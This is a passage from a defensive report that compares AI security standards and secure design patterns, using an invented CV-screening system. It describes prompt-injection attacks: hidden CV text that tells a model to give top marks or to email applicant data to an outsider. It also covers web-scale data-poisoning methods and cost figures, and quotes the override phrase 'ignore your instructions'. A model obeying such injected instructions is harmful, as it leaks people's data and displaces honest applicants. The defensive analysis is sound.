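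Principles 5 to 9 apply to the development phase and cover assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Deployment has one principle, on what operators tell users about their data and the system's limitations. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and the end-of-life phase has one, on disposing of data and models. If the employer abandons the screening system, it has to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

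Of the 72 provisions, 57 belong to the two phases before deployment, so this is security by design in a fairly literal sense. But some of those 57, such as the one on maintaining an incident plan, apply for as long as the system runs.

### Requirements and recommendations

The UK government explains in its Code that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform to the ETSI standard has to meet every "shall" that applies to it, but can depart from a "should". The standard does not bind an organisation that makes no such claim, unless a contract or law requires it to comply. Of the provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

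The broadest requirement is that developers and operators design and build AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It covers both robustness and cybersecurity, which the AI Act treats separately, so the cases of the two applicants with white text in their CVs, one careless and one dishonest, both fall under it.

Another "shall" requirement limits the system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. The screening system may need to send an interview invitation, but it has little need to read the recruiter's inbox. Without that access, a successful hidden instruction cannot make it leak old emails.

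Developers and operators also have to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The company therefore has to test the version it licensed rather than rely on the model firm's published scores. But the provision does not specify which evaluations to repeat. A general language test would arguably satisfy it, but would reveal very little about how the model handles CVs.

Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs for anomalies, poisoning or data drift (a change in the inputs a system receives) is only recommended. An operator can therefore meet the requirement without ever reading its logs. Unread logs would still help investigators after an incident, but only if someone noticed it some other way.

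The same pattern appears with recovery. Developers and operators must create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but it is only a recommendation ("should") that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, meaning a verified saved version of the data, model and settings. Without such a version, a recovery plan for a poisoned model seems to have nothing to restore. A strict assessor could argue that a plan that cannot restore a working model has failed its test, and so treat the recommendation as part of the requirement.

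The standard also recommends using independent security testers, monitoring performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security, and treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. Only three of the ten provisions under the principles on testing and monitoring contain a "shall", compared with 46 of the 62 in the rest of the standard, or almost three quarters. Skilled independent testers are presumably scarce and expensive, which may explain why using them is optional, but it does not explain why looking at existing logs is also optional.

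For a provider under the AI Act, this is the standard's main weakness. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, but a system whose accuracy fell by half a percentage point every month could meet every mandatory provision ("shall") in EN 304 223. Anyone who uses the standard to prepare for Article 15 should treat its recommendations on testing and monitoring as requirements.

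### A standard without numbers

ETSI's 13 principles contain no numerical thresholds. They don't specify a minimum share of attacks that a system must resist, a deadline for security patches or a limit on how far performance may fall. This makes some provisions easy to assess and others very hard.

An assessor can readily tell whether the company has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, has an inventory of its assets, or releases cryptographic hashes (short codes that let a recipient check that a file hasn't changed) with its model components. It is harder to establish whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If one screening system resists 190 of 200 test attacks and a competitor's resists 120 (these figures are illustrative), the standard doesn't determine whether the second has failed. It is also unclear whether the first has passed, since the attacks may have been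 easy.

The assessor has to judge the result against the company's own threat model, which states what the company wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do. Before testing, the company can write down which attacks it will try and how many successes it will tolerate. The assessor can then check whether the reasons for these choices are sound and whether the company kept to its limit. ETSI has a companion specification on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, and a guide with implementation examples, TR 104 128. Even so, two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

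A more serious problem is that operators are to choose their controls according to their own "corporate risk tolerance", along with cost and other considerations. A business may reasonably accept that a few manipulated CVs will get through, because a bad interview wastes only an hour, but the honest applicant who lost that interview slot is harmed in a different way. Article 9 of the AI Act is concerned with harm to people like that applicant, so a company cannot use its own risk tolerance to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

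The reasons for general wording in Article 15 also apply to EN 304 223, which covers systems as different as chatbots and medical software. But the standard sets no figures, so a buyer who is told that a company conforms to it learns mainly that the company has certain processes and documents. The employer should also ask for the test results.

### The chain in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, sent to national standards bodies for comment, is more closely tied to the law because its stated purpose is to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. If CEN-CENELEC completes the draft and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it will become a harmonised standard, and systems that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. It is meant for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

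After a clause on the overall framework, the headings of the draft follow a chain of seven steps. An instruction hidden in white type on a CV illustrates how a provider might work through them:

1. **Circumstances.** Strangers upload files to the screening system and have a strong motive to influence it.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** The language model cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from the text it is supposed to assess.
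3. **Threats.** An applicant hides a sentence telling the model to recommend them.
4. **Risks.** The company estimates how likely this is and how much harm it would do, then decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. **Measures.** The company removes invisible text before the model reads a CV.
6. **Tests.** It submits CVs with hidden instructions, in different formats and wordings, to see whether any still work.
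7. **Documents.** It records each step, and tells the employer what to watch for in the instructions for use.

The order is useful because it gives every measure a reason. The clause on vulnerabilities has a heading for their links to threats and measures, and the clause on threats has one for their links to vulnerabilities and measures. The documentation clause has headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing. An assessor could therefore trace a software filter back to the threat it addresses, or find that a threat has no corresponding measure. ETSI's standard also requires threat analysis, but most of its provisions apply regardless of what the analysis finds.

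The step from threats to risks may be the weak point in the chain. The draft uses the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. For "cybersecurity risk", however, it adapts a definition from another EU law, based on loss or disruption from an incident, and an accompanying note refers to harm to an organisation. By that definition, the risk from a single hidden instruction looks small, because it disrupts nothing and causes the employer almost no loss. By the Act's definition, the risk includes harm to the applicant whom the cheat displaced. The draft's introduction mentions fundamental rights and directs providers to consider risks to them within the system's overall risk management. Providers would be wise to count harm to applicants from the start.

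### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

CEN-CENELEC organises the clause on measures around the five items in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. Under each item, it uses the article's five verbs as headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A company can use the resulting 25 headings to see quickly where it has no measures.

In most security documents a "control" is any safeguard, but in this grid it is a verb meaning to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. Here is an invented example of how the screening company might fill in the row for data poisoning. It prevents poisoning by restricting who can change old recruiter verdicts, and detects it by comparing how often each college's graduates receive an "invite" verdict before and after every data update. It responds by halting retraining, and resolves the problem by restoring clean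 records and retraining the model. To control the consequences, it has recruiters check every rejection of the affected applicants until the new model has proved reliable.

The CEN-CENELEC draft defines data poisoning slightly more broadly than the AI Act. The Act describes it as manipulation of the training data set, while the draft also includes the poisoning of data that a system uses during operation or retrieves from a database. Tampering with the job descriptions that the screening model consults could therefore count as poisoning, even though the model is not trained on them. The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act, since it requires a small change to a typical input. A CV that an applicant has completely rewritten might not qualify, but it would still fall under the draft's definition of model evasion, which has no such limit.

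The grid has no row for prompt injection. Threats to generative models, including large language models, appear under a separate heading after the grid and are not divided by the five verbs. This is slightly inconvenient for the screening system, whose most obvious attacker is an applicant with a hidden instruction. The company can still apply the five verbs to prompt injection, and probably should, because the verbs come from the Act.

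The testing clause has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, where a team plays the attacker. Other headings cover the events in a system's life that trigger new tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. According to the scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal. This would fill the gap that ETSI leaves, but an objective criterion need not be a number. For example, "The provider has tested every attack in its threat analysis" is objective, but a provider could meet it even if the system did badly in those tests.

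### When a provider may do something else

Under one of the four principles in the draft's introduction, a provider may justify **alternative measures** where a technique is not reasonably attainable. The rationale is that techniques for securing AI are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every type of system.

The screening company would soon need this principle. One way to guard against model poisoning is to inspect the data used to train the pre-trained model, but the company only licenses the model, and the firm that supplies it may refuse to reveal that data. The company could instead verify that nobody has altered the model file since its release, test the model for suspicious behaviour on a wide range of CVs, and have the supplier agree by contract to report known incidents. It would then document why it could not inspect the data and what risk remains. For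 example, verifying the file offers no protection if someone poisoned the model before its release.

Without such a principle, providers of unusual systems might have to adopt techniques that don't work for them, or could not use the standard at all. But providers could also call a measure "not reasonably attainable" merely because it is expensive. The principle does not specify whether cost alone is a sufficient reason, nor does it expressly require the alternative to be as effective as the original measure. A convincing justification would therefore compare the two, with test results where possible. A related ETSI rule allows operators to use poorly documented or poorly secured models and components if they justify the decision in writing. Developers and operators must then also assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place.

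Neither European text is enough on its own. The CEN-CENELEC draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, while EN 304 223 covers several ordinary security practices, including staff training, access controls and incident plans. But EN 304 223 provides much less structure for analyzing individual attacks. The screening company could use ETSI's text as a baseline and the CEN-CENELEC draft to examine what is specific to its model.

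### Work in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly adapts security documents that organisations already use. Some of its drafts have recently changed names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new names do not limit the drafts to more powerful systems.

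The first of these documents, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used catalogue of security outcomes, to AI. It is a preliminary draft, IR 8596, published on 16 December. It covers three areas, which NIST calls Secure (securing an organisation's AI), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (protecting the organisation from attacks that use AI). Only Secure corresponds closely to Article 15.

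The draft gave each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. After more than 1,400 comments, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping these priorities because they differ between sectors and would quickly become outdated. A low ranking might also make it harder for a security team to get funding for something vital to its own organisation. These are fair points, but a small company with one security engineer would lose the document's most direct advice on where to start.

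Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the drafters used wherever they had found nothing specific to AI. Some argued that it could obscure real differences, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model parameters. NIST favours saying more plainly that no AI-specific considerations were identified for the security programme. It gives encryption as an example of a practice that AI doesn't change, since encrypting a model's parameters is no different from encrypting other stored data. The profile is not final. NIST had planned a full public draft for 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

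The second, more concrete project is a series of AI overlays for NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of these controls that experts have adapted to a particular use. NIST (2026) published an outline in January for the planned series, numbered IR 8605, which is to have an overview and volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers, and agents. NIST assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems in place, so the overlays deal only with what AI adds.

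One of the two example uses in the outline closely resembles the invented screening system. A predictive model scans résumés, predicts candidates' success and automates the first selection, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires. NIST presents this as an ordinary workflow, but it is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) identifies as a risk. Because the invented system uses a generative model to make a prediction, it may need two overlays, which NIST allows organisations to combine.

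The outline gives 11 sample controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the outline adds guidance on AI to them. For least privilege, for example, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, the running model and monitoring agents separate identities, each with access only to specific data and components. An attacker who takes over the monitoring software then cannot alter the training records. The other six are additions to the baseline, including threat modelling by developers and protection against the extraction of model information. Each sample refers to attacks in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, so readers can see what the control is for. NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy, focused on agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

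The overlays also contain few numbers. One control covers quality metrics, and NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that falls short of them, but the organisation defines the metrics itself. The overlays also seem to be running late. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and complete the series in 2027. NIST last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October, when the newest draft there was still the January outline.

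NIST published the final version of a third document, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. It extends NIST's framework for secure software development to generative AI and other large general-purpose models, and NIST still lists it among the sources for the overlays. It is probably most useful to the firm that makes the licensed model, but it is also meant for companies that build systems on such models and organisations that buy them.

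None of this is binding in Europe, but it could matter to a European provider with American customers. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs in the United States. That prediction concerns a preliminary draft, but voluntary guidance can become influential in this way.

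### The international guidance

ISO/IEC 27090, from the two main international standards organisations, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies vote on the text, when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May 2026. The European draft already bases its definition of data poisoning on the international one. Shared definitions may be the greatest benefit for a company that sells in several regions, because it can describe an attack once and use that description everywhere. But the guidance consists of recommendations, so an assessor cannot fail a system for departing from it.

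| Document | What it demands | Of whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines (2023) | Secure practices from design to operation | Organisations that develop AI systems | None |
| UK government, Code of Practice | 13 principles, with requirements and recommendations | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Voluntary |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | The same 13 principles; 49 of 72 provisions contain a "shall" | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Voluntary European Standard; no presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
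| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Analysis, measures, tests and records for AI-specific attacks | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None as a draft; a presumption of compliance if completed and cited in the Official Journal |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Security outcomes, with considerations specific to AI | Organisations that use AI or face attacks that use it | Voluntary; preliminary draft |
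| NIST, SP 800-53 overlays (IR 8605) | Specific controls on top of a moderate baseline | Organisations that use AI, with a separate volume for developers | None as a draft |
| NIST, SP 800-218A | Secure development practices for generative and general-purpose models | Makers of models and systems, and buyers | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary; still a draft in May 2026 |

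## Designing the system so that a fooled model does limited harm

Some of the controls in these standards are half a century old. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight security design principles, including least privilege. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list expanded on five principles that Saltzer had drawn from Multics, an early multi-user computer system. At the time, testers kept finding ways into general-purpose systems, and no known method could keep every flaw out of a large program. Without such a method, Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as a way to reduce flaws and limit the damage from those that remained.

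The phrase "secure by design" became a government slogan much later, with CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. Its main argument is that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security from before development starts. Makers had been selling products with vulnerabilities and leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense. The guidance also covers AI systems and models, though CISA says some practices may need adapting. CISA expects that products that are secure by design will still have vulnerabilities.

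The European standard EN 40000-1-2, published on 18 November 2026, supports the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. It covers a product's whole life, from design to decommissioning, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The October 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), described security by design as building in protection "from the concept phase throughout the entire product lifecycle". It named seven elements: least privilege, few points of entry, several layers of defence, secure coding, no reliance on secrecy, design that keeps users safe even when they make mistakes, and security measures that last until disposal. That description is only informative in the draft. The requirements are in later clauses, on matters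 such as risk assessment, architecture and testing, so a provider has to show what it did under those clauses.

### Four principles applied to the screening system

**Least privilege** means that every program and user has only the access needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline clerk who can book and cancel seats but cannot print the passenger list. Similarly, to score a CV, the screening model needs only that CV and the job criteria, not the other applications in the database. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake and leave fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

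**Separation of privilege** means that an important action requires two separate approvals, so that a single deception is not enough to trigger it. The company could require both a high score and a recruiter's approval before the system sends an invitation. But if the recruiter decides by reading the model's summary of the CV, one sentence hidden in the CV may secure both the score and the approval.

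**Safe defaults** refuse anything not explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of prohibitions because its failures are easier to notice. A filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore your instructions" lets a new wording through unnoticed. A rule that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 100 may wrongly reject a legitimate output, but the system then visibly stops and staff can fix the rule. CISA and the European draft use "secure by default" for the related idea that a product should arrive with safe settings already on. The screening company could ship its product with the email connection off and warn any employer that turns it on.

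**Layered defence**, which the 1975 list does not include, puts several safeguards in an attacker's way. The layers need to fail for different reasons. Suppose one filter misses 10 of every 100 hidden instructions and another misses 20. If their failures are independent, 2 in 100 get past both, but if the second filter misses everything the first one misses, all 10 get through. Two language models that both look for suspicious wording will probably fail together more often than a language model combined with a limit on permissions.

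### What changes when a component follows instructions

Designers normally set a program's permissions on the assumption that it does what its code specifies, so an attacker has to find a bug or steal a password to make it do anything else. A language model receives its instructions and the text it should assess in the same form, and may confuse the two. Whoever wrote that text could then use any of the model's permissions. The attacker doesn't have to break in, because applicants are supposed to upload documents.

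Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Training a model to ignore injected instructions and filtering its inputs both help, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that adversarial examples remained an open problem in image recognition after more than a decade of research. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be reliably safe, and that it is more promising to build agents for specific tasks, with restrictions that hold even when the model is fooled.

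### A threat model for the screening system

To decide which restrictions it needs, the company can start from a threat model. CISA recommends tailoring one to the product during development, and the European draft makes threat modelling part of risk analysis. An invented version for the screening system might look like this:

| Attacker | Entry point | Asset at risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
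| Applicant who wants an interview | CV or cover letter | The applicant's own score | An honest applicant loses a place |
| Applicant who wants to harm rivals | CV that contains instructions about other candidates | Other people's scores | Unfair rejections |
| Data thief posing as an applicant | Hidden instruction in a CV | Applicant database, email account | Personal data leaks, or false messages go out in the employer's name |
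| Dishonest recruiter | The recruiter's own login | Scores and records | Favouritism that looks like normal use |
| Someone who has tampered with the licensed model | Model file | All scores | Errors that appear only on certain inputs |
| Vandal | Thousands of fake uploads | Availability, recruiters' time | Delays for everyone |

The company also has to state what these people know. An applicant can read the job advertisement and may apply to several employers that use the same product, learning a little each time. The instructions to the model are confidential, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. It is safer to assume that a determined attacker has seen the instructions.

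The two most likely uses of a hidden instruction call for different defences. Using one to cheat the way to an interview is probably common, and each case does limited harm. Using one to steal the database is probably rare but could affect everyone who has ever applied. Tight permissions can prevent almost all of the theft but very little of the cheating.

### One hidden instruction, two designs

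Suppose a CV contains instructions for the model in very pale grey text, which the filter for white text has missed. The instructions are to award top marks, look up all the other applicants and email their details to an outside address.

In the *connected design*, the model can search the whole applicant database and send email from the employer's account. A recruiter asks it to process the day's applications. The model reads the CV, treats the pale line as part of its task, runs the search and sends the message. No access check fails, because the model has permission to do both, and the recruiter sees only a strong new candidate. If the database holds 40,000 applications (an illustrative figure), one CV can expose them all.

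In the *score-only design*, ordinary software starts a fresh model call for each CV. It supplies the job criteria and that one document, and accepts only a whole number from 0 to 100 in return. The model has no tools and no access to the database, so it cannot look up the other applicants. Even if it knew their details, it could not pass them on in the score, because a number with 101 possible values carries about as much information as a single typed character.

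The request for top marks can still succeed. If it raises the score from 41 to 95 and the employer interviews the ten highest scorers, the applicant who would have come tenth loses the interview. The score-only design reduces the loss from 40,000 people's data to one interview.

Processing each CV in a separate call matters as much as giving the model no tools. If the model read all the CVs together, an instruction hidden in one could lead it to mark down everybody who had worked for a certain company. Recruiters will also want reasons for a score, but a free-text explanation would bring back some of the risk, because the hidden instruction could then influence what the recruiter reads or insert a link for them to click.

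The score-only design is also easier to describe to a regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that developers can set clear bounds on a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. This assumption holds quite well for a component that can only return a number, but is harder to maintain for agents that choose their own actions.

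### Six patterns for restricting untrusted text

Not every product can manage with a single number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for systems that have to do more:

- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so text in the results cannot influence it.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, a hidden instruction in the calendar cannot add a recipient, but can still change the body of the email.
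- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted result, such as a number. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only these results, then combines them.
- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the answers by reference, like sealed envelopes, and conventional software opens them only when a tool needs the contents.
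- **Code, then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's original request once it has served its purpose, so that instructions hidden in it cannot affect the final answer.

A case study of a résumé-screening assistant compares four designs. Feeding all the résumés to one model leaves it highly vulnerable to prompt injection. Ranking résumés by their similarity to the job requirements avoids this, because no language model reads the raw text. The danger returns if a model then summarises the best matches, because an attacker can copy enough of the job advertisement to be among them. The map-reduce design uses an isolated model to score each résumé or convert it into fixed fields, such as years of experience. For summaries, a privileged model writes a template with gaps, and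 quarantined models supply the values.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce design robust to prompt injection, while acknowledging that a malicious résumé can still raise its own ranking. They say of the similarity-based design that an applicant could get the same boost by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. This is little reassurance in recruitment, because an unqualified applicant who writes a good-looking résumé has to make false claims, which the employer can check and later hold against them, while a hidden instruction raises the score without any such claim.

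Having the quarantined model fill in fixed fields is probably better than having it return a score directly. If it may return only facts such as "eight years' experience" and "degree in nursing", and ordinary code computes the score from them, a successful injection has to produce a false fact, which a recruiter can compare with the visible CV. This design is less flexible, since an unusual career may not fit the fields.

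### CaMeL and the cost of stricter rules

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working example of the code-then-execute pattern. It combines two separate models with older techniques for tracking where information comes from, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of its successors, explains. Suppose a recruiter asks a CaMeL-style assistant to invite the three best applicants:

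1. The planning model sees the recruiter's request, but no CVs, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a CV, the interpreter gives the CV to a quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records, for example, that it came from an untrusted document.
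5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The quarantined model has no tools, so an injection cannot add a tool call, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) observes, but the injection can still corrupt a value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the models does not by itself protect the data passing between them. The tags and policies are there to protect that data. For example, a policy could block the system from sending a file on all the applicants to an address that came from a CV.

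Policies can easily be too strict. An applicant's real email address also comes from the CV, so a rule against sending anything to an address from an untrusted document would block every invitation. The company would need a more specific rule that allows invitations to the address in the applicant's own CV, provided they contain no one else's data.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the drawbacks of this approach by rerunning CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The banking part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacks for each. They ran every task three times, with CaMeL's policy checks off and on, and compared the results with those of their own agent, Randori. They tested CaMeL with two language models and Randori with three. The counts for CaMeL cover only the attacked runs that finished.

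| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 runs |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 runs |
| Randori | 65% to 75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

Switching on the policy checks stopped the last few attacks but reduced CaMeL's usefulness by almost half. The exact loss is uncertain because, with only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in TypeGuard, another system with strict policies, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks without the policies and 8 with them.

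The agent in the row with policy checks off still had some protection, because CaMeL kept its two models apart. That separation seems to have provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a legitimate plan. But a benchmark uses the same attacks against every system, and an attacker who knew that the policies were off could target the weaknesses that the separation leaves. One task required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model defeated the purpose of the design by writing a program that could carry out whatever the file contained.

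Randori tracks the origin of every value and always keeps its checks on. Garby and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that, roughly, changing the untrusted data in Randori cannot change the probability of any trusted result. CaMeL has no such proof, and they found cases where its tracking missed a flow of information. Randori stays useful partly because its programs can *endorse* untrusted data, or explicitly treat it as trusted. Without endorsement, the task completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. The proof does not cover what a program has endorsed, and a carelessly written plan could endorse too much.

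Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of defences that track information, because the user has asked for the file to determine the outcome. The screening system has the same problem with every CV. The score has to depend on the CV, and no rule about where text comes from can separate an applicant's real experience from a sentence that asks for top marks, since both come from the same file.

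Other work from 2026 extends CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* verifies a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the separation to agents that operate a computer directly. It restricts how the system can call the quarantined model and adds redundancy there, instead of using security policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with injections that pass from one agent to another. This would matter to the screening company if it handed its results to a separate scheduling agent, which might trust a note because it came from a colleague's system.

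### Leaving the model out

The company can avoid some of these problems by using the language model less. CISA advises manufacturers to prioritize protective features over appealing ones that increase the attack surface, and ETSI's provision on unneeded model abilities has a similar aim. Saltzer and Schroeder give another reason to keep a design small and simple, a principle they call *economy of mechanism*. Ordinary use doesn't reveal security flaws, so somebody has to inspect the design closely, which is feasible only if the design is small.

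An online form can ask for qualifications and dates in separate fields, so no model has to extract them. A fixed script can send the standard invitation after a recruiter clicks a button. For a driving job, a rule can check whether the applicant has entered the right class of licence. An employer with 12 applicants may not need any screening.

Simple rules also cause errors, such as when the old program rejected anyone who didn't use the word "degree", but these errors are easier to correct. The model is worth its risks mainly when the task requires understanding free text, such as judging whether experience in one industry is relevant to another.

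### Fallbacks that do not help the attacker

When the model is unavailable or returns something invalid, the safest response is for the software to make no decision and pass the application to a recruiter. Refusal is the safe default in access control, but in recruitment an automatic refusal would harm an applicant who may only have uploaded an unusual file. An automatic invitation would be no better, because cheats would quickly learn to make the model fail.

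Having recruiters review applications when the model fails works only while there are enough recruiters. Suppose the system receives 50 applications a day and a recruiter needs six minutes for each. If the model is down for a day, the backlog takes one recruiter five hours. If a vandal uploads 800 files designed to make the model fail, the backlog takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. The fallback therefore needs its own protection, such as a limit on uploads per account and a separate queue for suspicious files.

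A second model can take over during an outage, but the same hidden instruction may well fool it too, particularly if it comes from the same family. Backup rules are a better reserve during an attack because they don't follow instructions in a CV. They will probably be less accurate, though, and the 92% accuracy in the instructions for use does not apply to them. The company should measure the rules' accuracy separately and have recruiters check the rejections the rules produce.

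### When human review adds protection

A recruiter's approval is the most obvious safeguard and the easiest to overestimate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, that users stop reading prompts they find annoying, and that lay users often rely too much on an algorithm's output. The studies they cite are about mental fatigue, privacy notices in apps and trust in algorithms in general, so they are only indirect evidence about recruiters. Still, they give little reason to expect careful review from a recruiter who has to click "confirm" 50 times a day.

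Review helps most when the recruiter has evidence the attacker could not influence. The model's summary is poor evidence because a hidden instruction may have shaped it. The original CV is better, but a recruiter cannot see the pale line that misled the model. The screen could therefore highlight any extracted text that a person would not notice, and link each extracted fact to its source passage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend such links but caution that they are hard to make reliable and that users may ignore them if checking becomes tedious.

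The employer should also have recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing their scores, because checking the shortlist can expose a cheat but not the person the cheat displaced. If the recruiters would have invited many of the applicants in the sample, the scoring is faulty, whether or not anyone has attacked it. When the employer finds a manipulated CV, it should restore the displaced applicant's place on the shortlist.

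Finally, the recruiter needs the time and authority to disagree, and must review the case before the decision takes effect. Carefully reviewing a few doubtful cases is probably more useful than quickly confirming every case. In the connected design, however, even a careful review may come too late, because the model can send the database to an outsider before anyone opens the shortlist.

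## Protecting training data and model components

Limiting the model's permissions does not prevent tampering with its training data or with the licensed model. Such tampering could lead the model to give an unsuitable applicant a top score, even if the CV contains no hidden instruction.

The table follows the old applications and the licensed model from their source to the finished system.

| Step | What someone can alter | Check that could notice | What the check misses |
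|---|---|---|---|
| Employer exports old applications | Verdicts | Comparison with the employer's original log | Verdicts that were dishonest from the start |
| Company stores and cleans them | Any record | Hash of each saved version, log of who changed what | Changes made before the first hash |
| Company assembles the fine-tuning set | The choice and mix of records | Counts by source and verdict | Poison spread thinly over many sources |
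| Model firm collects web text | Pages and comments | Filters, records of origin | Poison in ordinary prose |
| Company downloads the model | The file | Hash and signature | Anything the firm's own training introduced |
| Company loads the model | Code hidden in the file | File format that cannot hold code | Poisoned parameters |
| Company fine-tunes the model | Settings, training software | Tests on the finished model | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

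The checks on files are cheap and reliable. It is much harder to check what the data teaches the model.

### How poison gets into web data

By 2023, researchers knew that a little bad data could change a model, but it was less clear how an outsider would get it into a large training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways, one of which used expired web domains. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user had to download the pictures. When a domain expired, anyone could buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of one dataset) was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

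The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before it made one of its regular copies for download. The schedule was predictable, so a false edit could end up in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have affected 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as blocked accounts. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the domain attack.

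Six of the image datasets later added hashes that expose swapped pictures. A newer study, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated planted comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

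0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. An attacker who targeted pages with comment sections would need to try about 6,300, if every site accepted the post. The filters did little to keep poisoned pages out, since pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%).

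### Whether larger models need more poison

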